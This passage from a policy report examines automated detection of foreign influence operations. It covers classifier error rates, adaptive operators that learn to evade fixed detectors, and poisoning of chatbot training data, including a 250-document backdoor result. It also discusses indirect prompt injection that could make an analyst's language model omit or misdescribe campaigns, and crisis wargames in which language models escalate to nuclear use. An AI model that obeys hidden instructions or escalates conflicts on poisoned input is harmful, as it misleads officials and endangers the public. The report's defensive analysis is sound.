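The precision figures are far better than the 14% in the Moldovan example. That is plausible, because nudity and copies of known scams are easier to recognise than a foreign operator's account. But on a large platform, even a small error rate means many wrongful removals. TikTok removed about 112 million items in the EU in those six months, roughly 105 million of them automatically, and later confirmed 97.6% of the automated decisions as correct. The other 2.4% would be about 2.5 million wrongful removals, or nearly 14,000 a day.

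An average can also hide poor results in smaller languages. Only Facebook and Instagram gave figures for all 24 official EU languages. X covered seven, so speakers of the other 17 can't check how well its systems work in their languages.

Appeals are another source of evidence. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), platforms have reversed almost 50 million of the 165 million decisions that users have challenged since the Act took effect, or 30%. This isn't the error rate for moderation as a whole, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a good case, and many who were wronged never appeal. In India, by comparison, users whose posts Meta restricts at the authorities' request may not learn whom to appeal to.

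Users can also take a dispute to an independent body such as Appeals Centre Europe, which decides whether a platform followed its own rules. Between April 2025 and March 2026 it reviewed the content in nearly 3,000 disputes, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). It disagreed with 52% of the removals it examined and with 63% of the decisions to leave content up. In more than 7,000 other cases it found for the user by default because the platform hadn't supplied the content, so those cases don't show who was right.

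The centre disagreed with the platform in 22 of 36 cases (61%) involving removals under rules on dangerous organisations and individuals. With so few cases, the underlying rate among such disputes could be anywhere from about 45% to 75%. The centre upheld all 12 misinformation removals it reviewed. These samples are small and self-selected, but they suggest that propaganda and terrorism rules don't all produce the same kind of mistake.

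### When people mislabelled Dutch media

People can make similar mistakes without a classifier. EUvsDisinfo, a website run by the EU's diplomatic service, publishes a database of pro-Kremlin disinformation. In early 2018 the database included articles from three Dutch outlets: the regional newspaper De Gelderlander, the satirical blog GeenStijl and the opinion site The Post Online. The articles had quoted pro-Kremlin sources or criticised Ukraine, according to *Dutch Parliament Approves Motion Calling To Disband EUvsDisinfo* (Schenk, 2018). Poynter (2018), an American journalism institute, reported that GeenStijl was listed because of a translation error.

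The outlets sued, and the Dutch parliament passed a motion calling for the project's closure. DutchNews (2018) reported that the interior minister, Kajsa Ollongren, had supported the site but backed down after the vote. On 8 March the EU team announced it had removed all three cases and conceded that it had "wrongly included" De Gelderlander's article, according to Lead Stories' *EUvsDisinfo Publicly Retracts Disinformation Labels After Lawsuit Threats And Political Pressure* (2018).

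The database held more than 3,500 cases at the time, so the three retractions amount to less than 0.1% of them. The true share of mistaken entries could be higher, since nobody checked the others as closely. The figure also isn't a false-positive rate, which would require knowing how many harmless articles the team examined.

The human reviewers treated quotations and opinions as signs of Russian influence, a mistake that a careless classifier would also make. But the outlets could see the entries, find out who had written them and go to court. An outlet with a high score in an unpublished ministry ranking may never find out about the score, and so may never challenge it.

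### The harm from misses

Leaving hostile content up also harms people. Before the 2024 European Parliament elections, the Spanish fact-checkers at Maldita.es reported election disinformation to five platforms. The platforms took no visible action on 45% of it, according to Democracy Reporting International's *Access or Exit Democracy?* (2025). Facebook acted on 88% of the reported posts and YouTube on 24%. In another test, Science Feedback reported to X 125 posts that clearly broke EU sanctions, and X removed one of them.

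In these tests, people had already found and reported the posts, so a better detector would not have solved the problem. The platforms either disagreed with the reports or didn't act on them. Software could help more with accounts that nobody has reported. Democracy Reporting International, a Berlin-based group, found 735 TikTok accounts that posed as politicians or parties and had more than six million followers in total. TikTok removed 79% of the accounts after the group complained, but the group criticises TikTok for not looking for such accounts itself.

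Democracy Reporting International considers foreign campaigns a persistent threat but warns against overestimating them, because their volume is limited. Low recall, meaning that a system misses many of the items it should flag, is most worrying if the missed items are the ones that spread.

Human reviewers also make mistakes, as the Dutch labels and the blocked Al-Aqsa hashtag show. A classifier should not have to be perfect to replace them. But most appeal figures mix human and automated decisions, so they can't show whether people or classifiers make fewer errors. A fair comparison would give both the same random sample of posts and hide the classifier's scores from the reviewers.

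### Choosing a threshold

If both errors do harm, the right threshold depends on how much harm each one does. Suppose an account has a probability q of being hostile. Acting against it has an expected cost of (1 − q) × W, where W is the cost of wrongly acting against an innocent account. Leaving it alone has an expected cost of q × M, where M is the cost of missing a hostile one. Acting is the better choice when:

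q > W ÷ (W + M)

In this table the cost of a miss is always 10, and the other costs are invented for illustration.

| Action | Cost if the account is innocent | Act when the chance that it is hostile exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| An analyst reads the account | 1 | 9% |
| The platform hides a post for a day and tells the author | 5 | 33% |
| The platform permanently deletes the account | 40 | 80% |
| The government publicly accuses the owner of working for a foreign state | 190 | 95% |

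The 14% precision in the Moldovan example would be good enough for the first action. At ten minutes per account, ten analysts working seven hours a day could check all 3,467 flagged accounts in just over eight days and still find 85% of the bots. Checking all 30,297 accounts would take them 72 days. But using the same list for automatic deletions would silence nearly 3,000 people to remove about 500 bots. Deleting only the accounts with the highest scores would be safer, but the ministry would need to measure how much safer.

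Developers often decide how to weigh false alarms against misses before any official sees the system. Tian and Rizoiu's detector gains one point for a correct decision, loses one for a false alarm and loses two for a miss. Leaving aside a small penalty for waiting, it scores best by flagging any account with more than a 40% chance of being hostile. That threshold may suit a research project or a tool that sends accounts to an analyst, but it would be low for deleting accounts.

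The percentage can be misleading if the share of hostile accounts differs from the share in the model's training data. If a model learned from equal numbers of hostile and ordinary accounts, a Moldovan commenter scored at 40% would have only about a 1.3% chance of being a bot. A government therefore has to adjust the scores to its own traffic before applying any of these thresholds.

Mistakes do much more harm when they can't be undone. A platform can restore a post within hours, but that does little for a Syrian witness whose channel and video are gone and who has lost the only other copy. A retraction may never reach everyone who saw an outlet called a Russian mouthpiece. The same is true of missed threats. Leaving a fake party account up for another week does little lasting harm, but a platform can't reach everyone who has already acted on a false report that their polling station has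 closed.

A temporary hold that expires unless a person confirms it can reduce the harm both from removing genuine material and from leaving fake material up. Delaying a genuine video by a day usually means it gets less attention, but on the day before an election the delay keeps voters from seeing it before they vote. The government should therefore require almost as much evidence for a hold at that point as for a permanent removal.

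## How can an adversary manipulate the classifiers?

Most of the error rates so far come from tests in which nobody was trying to fool the software, as someone will be in a hybrid conflict. A foreign intelligence service may want a classifier to miss the service's accounts, flag a critic, or attribute its activity to another country. It can also try to exhaust the people who check the results, or corrupt the data their systems learn from.

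| What the adversary wants | Method | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| To be missed | Evasion: changing how accounts behave | Real operators try it, and simulations have measured how well it can work |
| To get an opponent's lawful speech removed | Mass false reports, forged evidence | Documented on Facebook, partly confirmed on X |
| To have a third party blamed | Planting signs of another origin | Hiding the true origin is documented, while framing another state is feasible |
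| To exhaust or mislead the defenders | Flooding, poisoning | Flooding is documented, while the effect of poisoning is disputed |

### Going unnoticed

Detectors are much less accurate on unfamiliar operators, even when nobody is trying to evade them. Tian and Rizoiu trained detectors on one actor's Twitter accounts, using the text of the posts, how the posts spread, or both. The detectors' mean F1 was 0.84 to 0.92 on other accounts run by the same actor, but fell to 0.52 to 0.55 on a different actor's accounts, barely better than guessing.

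Their November 2026 experiment then added operators that adapt. It used 20 state-backed campaigns that Twitter had taken down, 12 for training and eight held back for testing. It worked like this:

1. Software learns to imitate the posting habits of real accounts from the 12 training campaigns. Some of these simulated operators get extra practice at attracting reactions, and others at evading a fixed detector.
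2. For each post, the operator chooses an emotion, whether to write or repost, and how long to wait. A language model writes the text.
3. A detector reads the account's history post by post and decides whether to flag the account, clear it or keep watching.
4. The operator and the detector take turns learning from the results.
5. After ten such contests, the researchers rank the operators by how often they escape, then train a final detector on them from easiest to hardest.

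The operators never see the detector's scores or its threshold. They learn only from whether it keeps watching, flags the account or clears it.

| | Detector trained only on archived campaigns | Detector also trained on adaptive operators |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive operators missed | 43% | 15% |
| Ordinary accounts flagged | 12% | 10% |
| F1 on actors absent from training | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| Accounts of Russian military intelligence (GRU) caught, at a 10% false-positive rate | 42% | 73% |
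| Worst miss rate after new operators practised against it | 81% | 23% |

Training against adaptive operators clearly helped, but 10% is still far too high a share of ordinary accounts to flag if removal is automatic. The last row matters most to a ministry that buys a detector and leaves it unchanged. For those figures, the researchers froze each detector and let new simulated operators practise against it for 100 rounds. After about 14 rounds, operators with a head start in evasion were beating the archive-trained detector more than half the time.

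These operators evaded detection by waiting longer between posts and reposting less, which made them look more like ordinary users. The archive-trained detector took about nine steps to reach a decision on them, compared with three for operators that copied the archived accounts.

Operators rewarded only for the reactions their posts were predicted to attract became easier to catch, and the fixed detector's score against them rose from 0.73 to 0.92. The most successful of them learned to repost emotional material about once a minute, as many of the archived campaigns were doing when Twitter caught them. This helps defenders, because an operation achieves little if users don't notice it.

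However, the trade-off between evading the classifiers and attracting reactions is only partial. When the operator with a head start in evasion also pursued reactions, its gain on the paper's measure of survival fell only from 32 to 29 percentage points. Operators that learned to attract reactions before learning to evade also kept most of their advantage in reactions.

The experiment shows that a detector that never changes gets much easier to beat once an operator can practise against it, but these figures don't predict how often real campaigns escape detection. Twitter released the archives between October 2018 and February 2021, before ChatGPT existed. They contain only operations that Twitter caught, so the simulated operators began by copying people who had failed to hide. The audience reactions were a model's predictions. The simulated operators also had few options, whereas real ones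 can buy old accounts or hire local people.

Real operators also study their opponents. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes ChatGPT users who were probably working for a private Chinese company with provincial government clients. They asked the chatbot to edit reports that analysed Facebook's recommendation and reporting systems. The reports advised using backup accounts and keeping each account's activity separate so that Facebook would not notice the coordination. Most of the posts OpenAI traced drew little or no visible engagement.

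Another network got round the checks on political advertising rather than a detector. According to Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), operators in France and Spain ran patriotic but non-political advertisements to build an audience, then put political posts into the same people's feeds. A classifier that assessed each advertisement separately would have had nothing to flag. About 184,200 accounts followed the network's Facebook pages.

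Meta found that every covert network described in that report used generative AI, and says it still caught them all through their behaviour, technical traces and links between accounts. This is encouraging evidence that networks can be detected even when they use fluent AI text. However, the report can't show how many networks escaped detection, because it includes only those Meta caught.

### Getting lawful speech removed

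Platforms let users report posts that break the rules, and software can use those reports to decide what to review or restrict. A system that simply counts reports will treat a thousand from one organisation the same as a thousand from unconnected people, even though the organisation's reports provide about as much evidence as a single report.

Supporters of governments have exploited this. Meta (2021) removed a network in Vietnam that had falsely reported activists and other critics of the government. A Facebook executive told Reuters that the operators filed "hundreds or thousands of reports" against their targets (BusinessWorld). Many also created accounts posing as the targets and then reported the real accounts as fake, according to Radio Free Asia's *Facebook removes accounts targeting critics of Vietnam's government*. Any software that looks for impersonators could then act against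 the victim. A year earlier, Facebook had suspended a network in Pakistan that included 453 Facebook accounts. Stanford University's *Reporting for Duty* found that the network used mass reporting to silence critics of Islam and of Pakistan.

A more recent case involves attempts to trigger automated enforcement. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked the chatbot to polish status reports on "cyber special operations". One status report claimed that operators had provoked the dissident Hui Bo into arguments on X and then filed thousands of complaints about his replies. It said that X had restricted his account as a result.

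OpenAI confirmed that X was restricting the account in November 2025, but could not confirm that anyone had sent the complaints. The user also suggested that some false reports included AI-generated screenshots as evidence. The user was writing a status report and so had reason to exaggerate success, and the accounts of Hui and two other targets were still active at the end of November.

The same user quoted a Chinese security official as saying that operators had also tried to get a takedown by sending a platform forged US county court documents. The official said the operators had not completed the attempt but thought the method was promising.

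Government takedown channels could be a more valuable target than user reports because platforms are more likely to comply with government requests. India's Sahyog portal lets officials submit links without evidence, and Meta reportedly removes those links without separate human review. A hostile state that deceived one official with forged evidence, or stole one official's login, could probably get lawful posts removed within minutes. This attack is feasible, but there seems to be no public case of a foreign state using it.

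### Having a third party blamed

Adversaries routinely hide the origin of their operations. Meta linked the network in France and Spain to freelancers whom Russians had likely hired to obscure its origin. Software that located the operators would have correctly placed them in France and Spain, but that result would have pointed away from the client. The Chinese operators in OpenAI's June report posed as Americans, including students, clerks and mothers.

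To frame a particular government, an operator must also make the evidence point to that government, and none of these cases shows anyone doing that to a classifier. It looks feasible, though. The simulated operators in Tian and Rizoiu's experiment changed their timing and reposting to resemble ordinary users. An operator could change the same two behaviors to imitate another state's known accounts, although the experiment did not test this. Attribution models can also err without an adversary. One trained on Iranian accounts also gave high scores to accounts run by Russian military intelligence.

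A hostile network could also make an innocent outlet look guilty by promoting it. Meta removed networks run by ANO Dialog, an organisation linked to the Russian state, that boosted genuine news stories. One promoted Reuters and Politico articles about Kirill Dmitriev, a Russian presidential representative, apparently to improve his image and borrow the outlets' credibility. But a system that scores websites by which accounts share them would also move those outlets closer to the Russian cluster. A small regional paper would be an easier target than Reuters, because analysts know less about it and a few hundred fake accounts could make up most of its visible audience.

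Payment records and login data are harder to plant than posting habits or shared links. The attribution framework treats both as technical evidence. Platforms hold most of this data, so a government that relies only on public posts is the easiest to mislead.

### Poisoning the material that systems read

Pravda is a network of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites that published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. It mostly republishes Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reported that researchers at the American Sunlight Project suspected the network was aimed at chatbots rather than people. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, said that leading chatbots had repeated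 the network's false claims in a third of their answers.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found much less support for disinformation in chatbots' answers. They put 13 questions to four chatbots, repeating each question and asking from two countries, and collected 416 answers. Only 5% of the answers supported the disinformation. Eight percent cited a Pravda site, and most of those cast doubt on the claim. The researchers also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions, for using obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and for including in its count answers that flagged a claim as false.

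They attribute the Pravda citations to "data voids", topics on which reliable sources have published little. All 34 answers that cited Pravda were among the 320 answers to the ten narrow questions. None of the 96 answers to the three questions about widely debunked claims cited it. If Pravda had distorted the chatbots' answers in general, some of those 96 should have cited its sites too.

That is a good argument against the broadest version of the fear, but it is less reassuring for an intelligence analyst. A monitoring unit asks every day about things ordinary users rarely ask about, such as an alleged laboratory in a named Armenian town, and often does so before any reliable outlet has covered the story. An operator can also create a data void by inventing an event and publishing the only pages about it. Alyukov and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they note that some voids may be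 artificial. Lawfare describes how AI systems that summarise such material reinforce it. The test was also small, used English, and ran on a single day in April 2025 with chatbots that are now old.

Planted text can reach a model through a web search while the model is answering, which developers can prevent by blocking the site. It can also enter the training data, where it is much harder to remove. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) looked for Pravda pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use for training. The archive held 37 English-language Pravda articles in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later, which is still a tiny share of the roughly two billion items in each monthly release.

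A model doesn't necessarily learn the material in the Common Crawl archive. DFRLab, a research lab at the Atlantic Council, gave an older Meta model the first sentence of a 2023 article by the Russian outlet RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. The model reproduced the rest almost word for word. But it reproduced nothing from a site run by Doppelganger, another Russian operation, although Common Crawl had saved nearly 10,000 of that site's pages. Common Crawl often saved pages from a pro-Chinese network without their text, because its software couldn't load it. The Meta model's training ended before Pravda published most of its material, so the test couldn't measure Pravda's effect.

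DFRLab also cites research by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute in which 250 malicious documents were enough to compromise a model. The main experiment trained models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Changing what a model says about Ukraine may take far more documents, because they would have to outweigh many accurate sources.

### Hostile text inside an analyst's system

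A classifier only scores posts, but a large language model that reads posts for an analyst can also follow instructions. It receives the analyst's request and the adversary's text as a single sequence of text. It usually distinguishes between them, but nothing in its basic design guarantees this. An adversary could therefore try to manipulate the model by hiding an instruction in a post or web page, an attack known as indirect prompt injection. The model might then leave a channel out of its briefing or describe a coordinated campaign as spontaneous.

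Meta takes the danger seriously enough to run a separate classifier on some of its AI products to look for instructions hidden in emails and search results. However, there is no well-documented case of an influence operation using hidden instructions to steer a government's monitoring system.

False content can mislead such a system even without hidden instructions. *War on Fakes*, a pro-Kremlin site launched the day before Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, copies the look and language of Western fact-checkers, according to Cardiff University's *Facing the Truth*. A model asked whether independent fact-checkers had examined a claim might count the site as one. If analysts accept the answer and developers later retrain the system on the analysts' verdicts, the error enters the training data.

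### Flooding the people who check

In June 2024 CheckFirst's *Operation Overload* exposed a pro-Russian campaign that had used emails and social media messages to ask more than 800 organisations, many of them news outlets, to verify fakes it had made itself. The campaign aimed to waste journalists' time, or to get fact-checkers to spread the stories by debunking them. In a later report, CheckFirst counted more than 700 further emails and nearly 600 pieces of fake content since September 2024, many using AI. These impersonated over 180 people and institutions.

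The effect seems to have faded where fact-checkers knew what to expect. SEE Check's *Operation Overload in SEE* found that greater awareness and better digital security had considerably reduced the burden on fact-checkers in Southeast Europe. The operation continues under several names, including Matryoshka. *Desinformation vor Landtagswahlen* (Smirnova and Meyer, 2026) reports that it has targeted German state elections since June 2026, and Euronews' *Matryoshka disinformation campaign takes aim at Spain's election* (2026) reported that it had turned to Spain's election by November.

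The same tactic could work against a ministry's review queue. At ten minutes per account, ten analysts can check 420 accounts in a seven-hour day. If the classifier flags 400 a day, they can keep up. If an adversary adds 800 decoys a day that score just as high, the analysts can check only 35% of the queue, and about 260 of the original 400 accounts go unchecked each day. The unit could raise its threshold and miss more real targets, or it could let the software act without review. Removing review would help an adversary who also wants innocent people flagged.

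Flooding is also one of the better arguments for automation, because software can easily group copies of the same fake so that a person needs to judge them only once. ISD's *An old dog with no new tricks* (2026) found weaknesses in the operation's German campaign that could help detect it in future elections.

### Which defences help?

Using several kinds of signal makes evasion harder. Tian and Rizoiu found that four published detectors that judge accounts one at a time had F1 scores of only 0.21 to 0.39 against the simulated operators with a head start in evasion. Two detectors that compare accounts with each other scored about 0.6. The test probably overstates the performance of those two, because the simulated operators had no reason to hide links between accounts, while the Chinese operators on Facebook planned to hide them. The signals also need to be independent, so that evading one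 doesn't mean evading the others. Posting times, shared links and copied text all come from public posts, so one careful operator can change all three.

Developers should also attack their own detectors before an adversary does, using more than one kind of attacker. In the same experiment, one detector had trained only against attackers that started with practice in evasion. When new attackers of that type practised against it, it missed 31% of them, but it missed 64% of attackers that started by copying the archived accounts. *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (2026) points out that detectors work from past campaigns and may not recognise new tactics, so developers need to repeat the attacks.

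Filtering training data can limit poisoning. Meta removes material from known influence operations, and DFRLab recommends that developers audit public archives such as Common Crawl. But Pravda's articles are mostly copies, so blocking its sites leaves the originals and other copies in place. A filter can also remove lawful reporting that quotes propaganda. For systems that read hostile text, a simpler protection is to limit what they can do. If the model that summarises posts has no access to the takedown portal, an instruction hidden in a post can distort a briefing but can't delete anything.

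Platforms can counter mass reporting by giving less weight to complaints from accounts that act together or have often been wrong. Government portals could require evidence with each request and confirm any court order with the court. These checks would add minutes or hours to each case, which is hard to fit into a three-hour deadline.

Agencies also rely on secrecy. Britain's technology department withheld documents about its monitoring platform, arguing that hostile states could use them to refine their techniques. The experiment with adaptive operators suggests that hiding a threshold gives limited protection. The attackers that raised the miss rate to 81% did so without seeing the threshold, using only what happened to their accounts. A real operator can get much the same information by watching which of its accounts stay active.

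Secrecy could still slow an operator down, because each failed attempt loses them an account. But accounts may be easy to replace. Meta found about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts that someone had mass-produced in Pakistan, probably for later use, which it treats as a fraud case. A platform could remove accounts in batches so that operators learn less from each removal, but hostile accounts would then stay up longer.

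Secrecy about how the classifiers work mostly harms the people they misclassify. An activist whose account is removed after a wave of false reports can't show that the reports were coordinated without knowing what triggered the removal. Secrecy also keeps outsiders from telling whether a detector failed on a new language or was deliberately fooled.

Exact thresholds and the signs that identify a live operation are worth protecting because they are far more useful to an adversary than other details. An independent auditor could still examine them in confidence. Once an operation knows it has been caught, there is less to protect. Meta, for example, publishes technical indicators from networks it has removed so that other researchers can use them. An agency could also publish its false-positive rate for each language and the date of its last adversarial test, since neither would tell an adversary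 how to change its posts.

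## Could automated judgements escalate a conflict?

A wrong attribution may come from a model's error or a false flag. Either way, it becomes dangerous between states only when a government acts on it. The accused government may then respond to what it sees as an unprovoked attack, and the accuser may take that response as proof that it was right.

### From a wrong alert to a hostile act

Suppose a ministry's software flags 300 accounts that are spreading a false story about poisoned tap water, and matches their posting habits to a known Russian operation. The match is wrong, because a local businessman paid for the posts to damage a competitor. If nobody catches the mistake, the case could go through these steps:

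| Step | What happens | Who decides today |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | The software rates the network as a Russian operation | Software, if analysts accept its rating unchecked |
| Takedown | Platforms remove the accounts | Officials and platforms, though software carries out some removals |
| Public accusation | The foreign minister names Russia | Ministers |
| Sanctions | The EU freezes the assets of people supposedly involved | The member states' governments, unanimously |
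| Expulsions | The government sends Russian diplomats home | Ministers |
| Cyber operation | A military or intelligence unit takes the supposed operator offline | Political leaders, or commanders they have authorised |
| Retaliation | Russia responds with measures of its own | The Russian government |

People still make every decision that directly targets another state. But the minister who names Russia probably reads a short summary rather than the posting data. If the analysts who wrote the summary never checked the software's match, that match in effect determines the accusation, and perhaps the sanctions too. Each step also makes it harder to back down, because a minister who has publicly accused Russia loses face by withdrawing the accusation.

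A mistaken automated attribution could realistically end in retaliation. Colley (2026) notes in *Counter-FIMI*, written for the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, that Russia targeted Western news outlets after the United States and European countries restricted RT and Sputnik. RT's link to the Russian state was clear without automated analysis, so those restrictions at least hit the right target. A government punished for something it had not done would have at least as strong a motive to retaliate.

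Colley describes an American cyberattack that took Russia's Internet Research Agency offline during the 2018 congressional elections. A similar operation based on a wrong attribution could hit an innocent company's servers, possibly in a third country. Colley warns that it isn't obvious what response to a cyberattack would be proportionate, so even a victim that wanted to avoid a wider conflict might overreact.

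### Faster and more forceful responses

European policy is moving towards earlier action. The EEAS published a Deterrence Playbook in March 2026 to shift the EU from reacting to operations to anticipating them, and it lists faster responses among its main aims. The Playbook borrows the idea of a "kill chain", which divides an attack into phases so that defenders can interrupt each one. Applied to an influence operation, the phases look roughly like this:

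- While a state is financing an operation and hiring contractors, the EU can freeze assets, and police can arrest people who have broken the law.
- While the contractors are acquiring accounts, websites and servers, police can seize equipment and service providers can cut off sanctioned customers.
- Once the material is online, platforms can remove accounts or limit their reach.

Acting early can prevent harm, but it means acting on less information. Before an operation has published anything, investigators may have only payments, website registrations and dormant accounts as evidence, and ordinary fraud can leave the same traces.

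The EEAS says its aim is "not to escalate, but to ensure accountability", and argues that hostile acts become normal if they have no consequences. Its tools are also non-military. By early 2026 the EU had sanctioned more than 200 people and organisations over information manipulation, and each listing needed the Council's unanimous agreement. If a false alert convinced one ministry, the other governments would still have to agree before the EU imposed sanctions, which is a strong safeguard if they have their own evidence.

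Colley also favours more forceful measures. He argues that governments shouldn't rule out targeting the people behind influence operations merely because they fear retaliation. His options include cyber operations, though he calls them high risk. However, he found good evidence only for short-term effects in his review. The European ban cut visits to RT's site from social media by 70%, but RT gradually got round it with mirror sites and new domain names. Two large campaigns, the Russian Doppelganger and the Chinese Spamouflage, kept operating at scale after major takedowns. If a forceful response usually only slows an operation temporarily, a government has little reason to accept a high risk of hitting the wrong target.

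Colley offers officials a checklist of 11 factors for judging that risk. They include how the accused state might respond and whether private diplomacy would work better than a public accusation, and they take time to assess properly.

### Less time to decide

Most engagement with a post comes within a few hours of its publication, as Colley notes, so taking down a false story late achieves little. But the best evidence about who is responsible usually arrives last. Software might detect coordinated posting within an hour, while a platform might take days to share login data and investigators might take weeks to trace a payment. A government that decides within a day has to rely on posting habits, which are a poor guide to the state responsible.

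A government that finds a fake video two days before an election can't wait weeks to respond. But it can tell voters the video is fake, and ask platforms to remove it, without saying who made it. Automation is riskier when a system combines these judgements, so that the same alert reports a fake and names a culprit.

### False corroboration between allies

An official who doubts an alert may feel reassured when an ally reports the same thing. How much the ally's report should reassure the official depends on whether the ally has new evidence.

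The arithmetic uses odds. If there is a 10% chance that Russia is behind a network, the odds are 1 to 9. A report that is ten times as likely to appear if Russia is responsible as if it isn't multiplies those odds by 10:

1:9 × 10 = 10:9, or 53%

If an ally then produces an independent report of equal strength, the odds rise again:

10:9 × 10 = 100:9, or 92%

But if the ally's report merely repeats the first one, it adds nothing, and the right figure is still 53%.

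| Reports naming Russia | Probability if all are independent | Probability if all repeat the first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 53% | 53% |
| 2 | 92% | 53% |
| 3 | 99% | 53% |

A government that makes public accusations only when it is at least 95% sure would accuse Russia if it counted three copies of one report as separate evidence, even though the real probability was only slightly above 50%. In many cases, the reports will overlap only partly. If the ally's report draws partly on the same posts and should only double the odds, the probability is 69%.

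Automation makes it harder to tell whether matching judgements from two countries are independent. Two allies may buy the same software, or train different software on the same published attributions, and so make the same mistake without either copying the other. A language model in one country might also read another country's alert in a shared database and restate it in new words. To a third country, the alert and its restatement would look like two separate analyses.

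Sharing is still valuable, since no country sees everything. EU governments have had a Rapid Alert System since 2018, and the EEAS records incidents in a standard format so that others can use them. The danger comes when governments lose track of where a report originated. Colley observes that an attribution looks more credible when many states make it together. That can help deter an attacker, but the states may all be relying on the same evidence.

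The EEAS warns that people who share information only within the same analytical circles may keep repeating the same findings. It recommends working with police, regulators and financial investigators, who hold different kinds of evidence. That evidence can also count against the original alert. In the tap-water case, bank records might show payments from the local businessman. If such records were ten times as likely to turn up when Russia wasn't involved, finding them would lower the probability of Russian involvement from 53% back to 10%.

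### Systems that react to each other

Two automated systems could also escalate a dispute without anyone choosing to. Suppose country A's software wrongly blocks ten of country B's channels. B's software treats this as an attack and blocks some of A's channels in return, and A's software responds in the same way. What happens next depends on how many channels each side blocks for every channel it loses:

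- If each blocks 0.8 for every one it loses, the responses get smaller and the dispute ends after about 50 blocks in total.
- If each blocks 1.2 for every one it loses, the responses keep growing, and the tenth one alone covers 62 channels.

Two automated systems could escalate a conflict even if both follow their rules perfectly. Ten rounds of responses might take weeks if ministers have to approve each one, and someone would probably ask how the dispute began. Software that responds within an hour could go through all ten overnight.

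This danger remains hypothetical because it requires automation on both sides, and public evidence suggests that officials in India and Russia, for example, still choose what to block. A dispute involving only blocked channels would do limited damage. It would become more serious if officials on each side received a report of a large hostile campaign and didn't know that their own software had helped cause it.

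### The 1983 false alarm

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He thought a real first strike would involve far more missiles, he distrusted the new system, and ground radar showed no missiles. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had apparently triggered the alarm.

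The Petrov case shows the value of independent evidence, because the radar didn't share the satellites' weakness. An information-security alert is harder to judge. Radar would have detected real missiles within minutes, but the origin of an influence campaign can stay uncertain for years. Petrov could also dismiss a five-missile attack as implausible, but a real influence operation may well use only five accounts.

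The stakes were far higher in 1983, because a government can withdraw an accusation but not a nuclear strike. An official who suspects that an influence alert is false can also usually wait a day before acting. Petrov's good judgement doesn't show how often people in his position would catch such an error.

### Crisis games played by language models

Researchers have tested how AI behaves in a crisis by having language models play the leaders of countries. The researchers describe a situation, and the models choose a response.

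Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, tested five language models in a simulation of eight countries. In each run, the same model controlled all eight. On each of 14 simulated days, every country chose from 27 actions, from peace talks to nuclear attack. The researchers ran each model ten times in each of three scenarios and scored the actions from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear use. All the models escalated at the start, and none showed significant de-escalation over the 14 days.

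One scenario opened with a cyberattack, which makes it the closest to hybrid conflict. Compared with the neutral opening, the average score rose for GPT-4 (from 9.8 to 11.8) and Llama 2 (from 4.4 to 5.8). It fell for GPT-3.5 (from 20.9 to 17.8), Claude 2 (from 4.8 to 3.4) and a version of GPT-4 without safety training. Scores varied much more between models than between the two openings.

Those models are now old, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that Xu and colleagues got similar results from 12 newer ones in 2025. In a partial replication, *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) gave one small model a short instruction to think about de-escalation before acting. Its average escalation score fell by 57%, from 6.4 to 2.8. Making its answers less random cut the score by 48%. They conclude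 that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.

The experiment shows that an instruction can make a model escalate less than it does by default, which implies that a different instruction could make it escalate more. However, the experiment measured only how much the model escalated, not whether its decisions served the country it was advising.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, February 2026) reports on 21 nuclear crisis games between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Both players moved at the same time. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intended action and chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

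Deadlines seemed to make GPT-5.2 much more likely to escalate. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. This fits the worry about having less time to decide, but the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the storylines.

Payne's accident rule is even more relevant to automated errors. The software occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more severe action, and the opponent did not know that it was a mistake. Accidents occurred in 86% of the games. Players reached all-out nuclear war three times, and in two of those cases GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme action that the accident rule raised to the maximum. A government hit by another state's malfunctioning software would face the same problem, because it would see the damage but have to guess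 the intention.

The games also give some idea of how similar systems might react to each other. When Claude Sonnet 4 played against a copy of itself, the game reached nuclear use on the fourth turn and ended on the seventh. When GPT-5.2 played against itself, the game lasted all 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear threats.

A much larger test, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026), had less alarming results. It collected about 380,000 answers from eight models, using many versions of 151 short scenarios. An American think tank produced it with Scale AI, which has worked on military decision systems for the US government. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, every model chose nuclear use less than 2% of the time, although nuclear threats made up 8% to 22% of answers, depending on the model.

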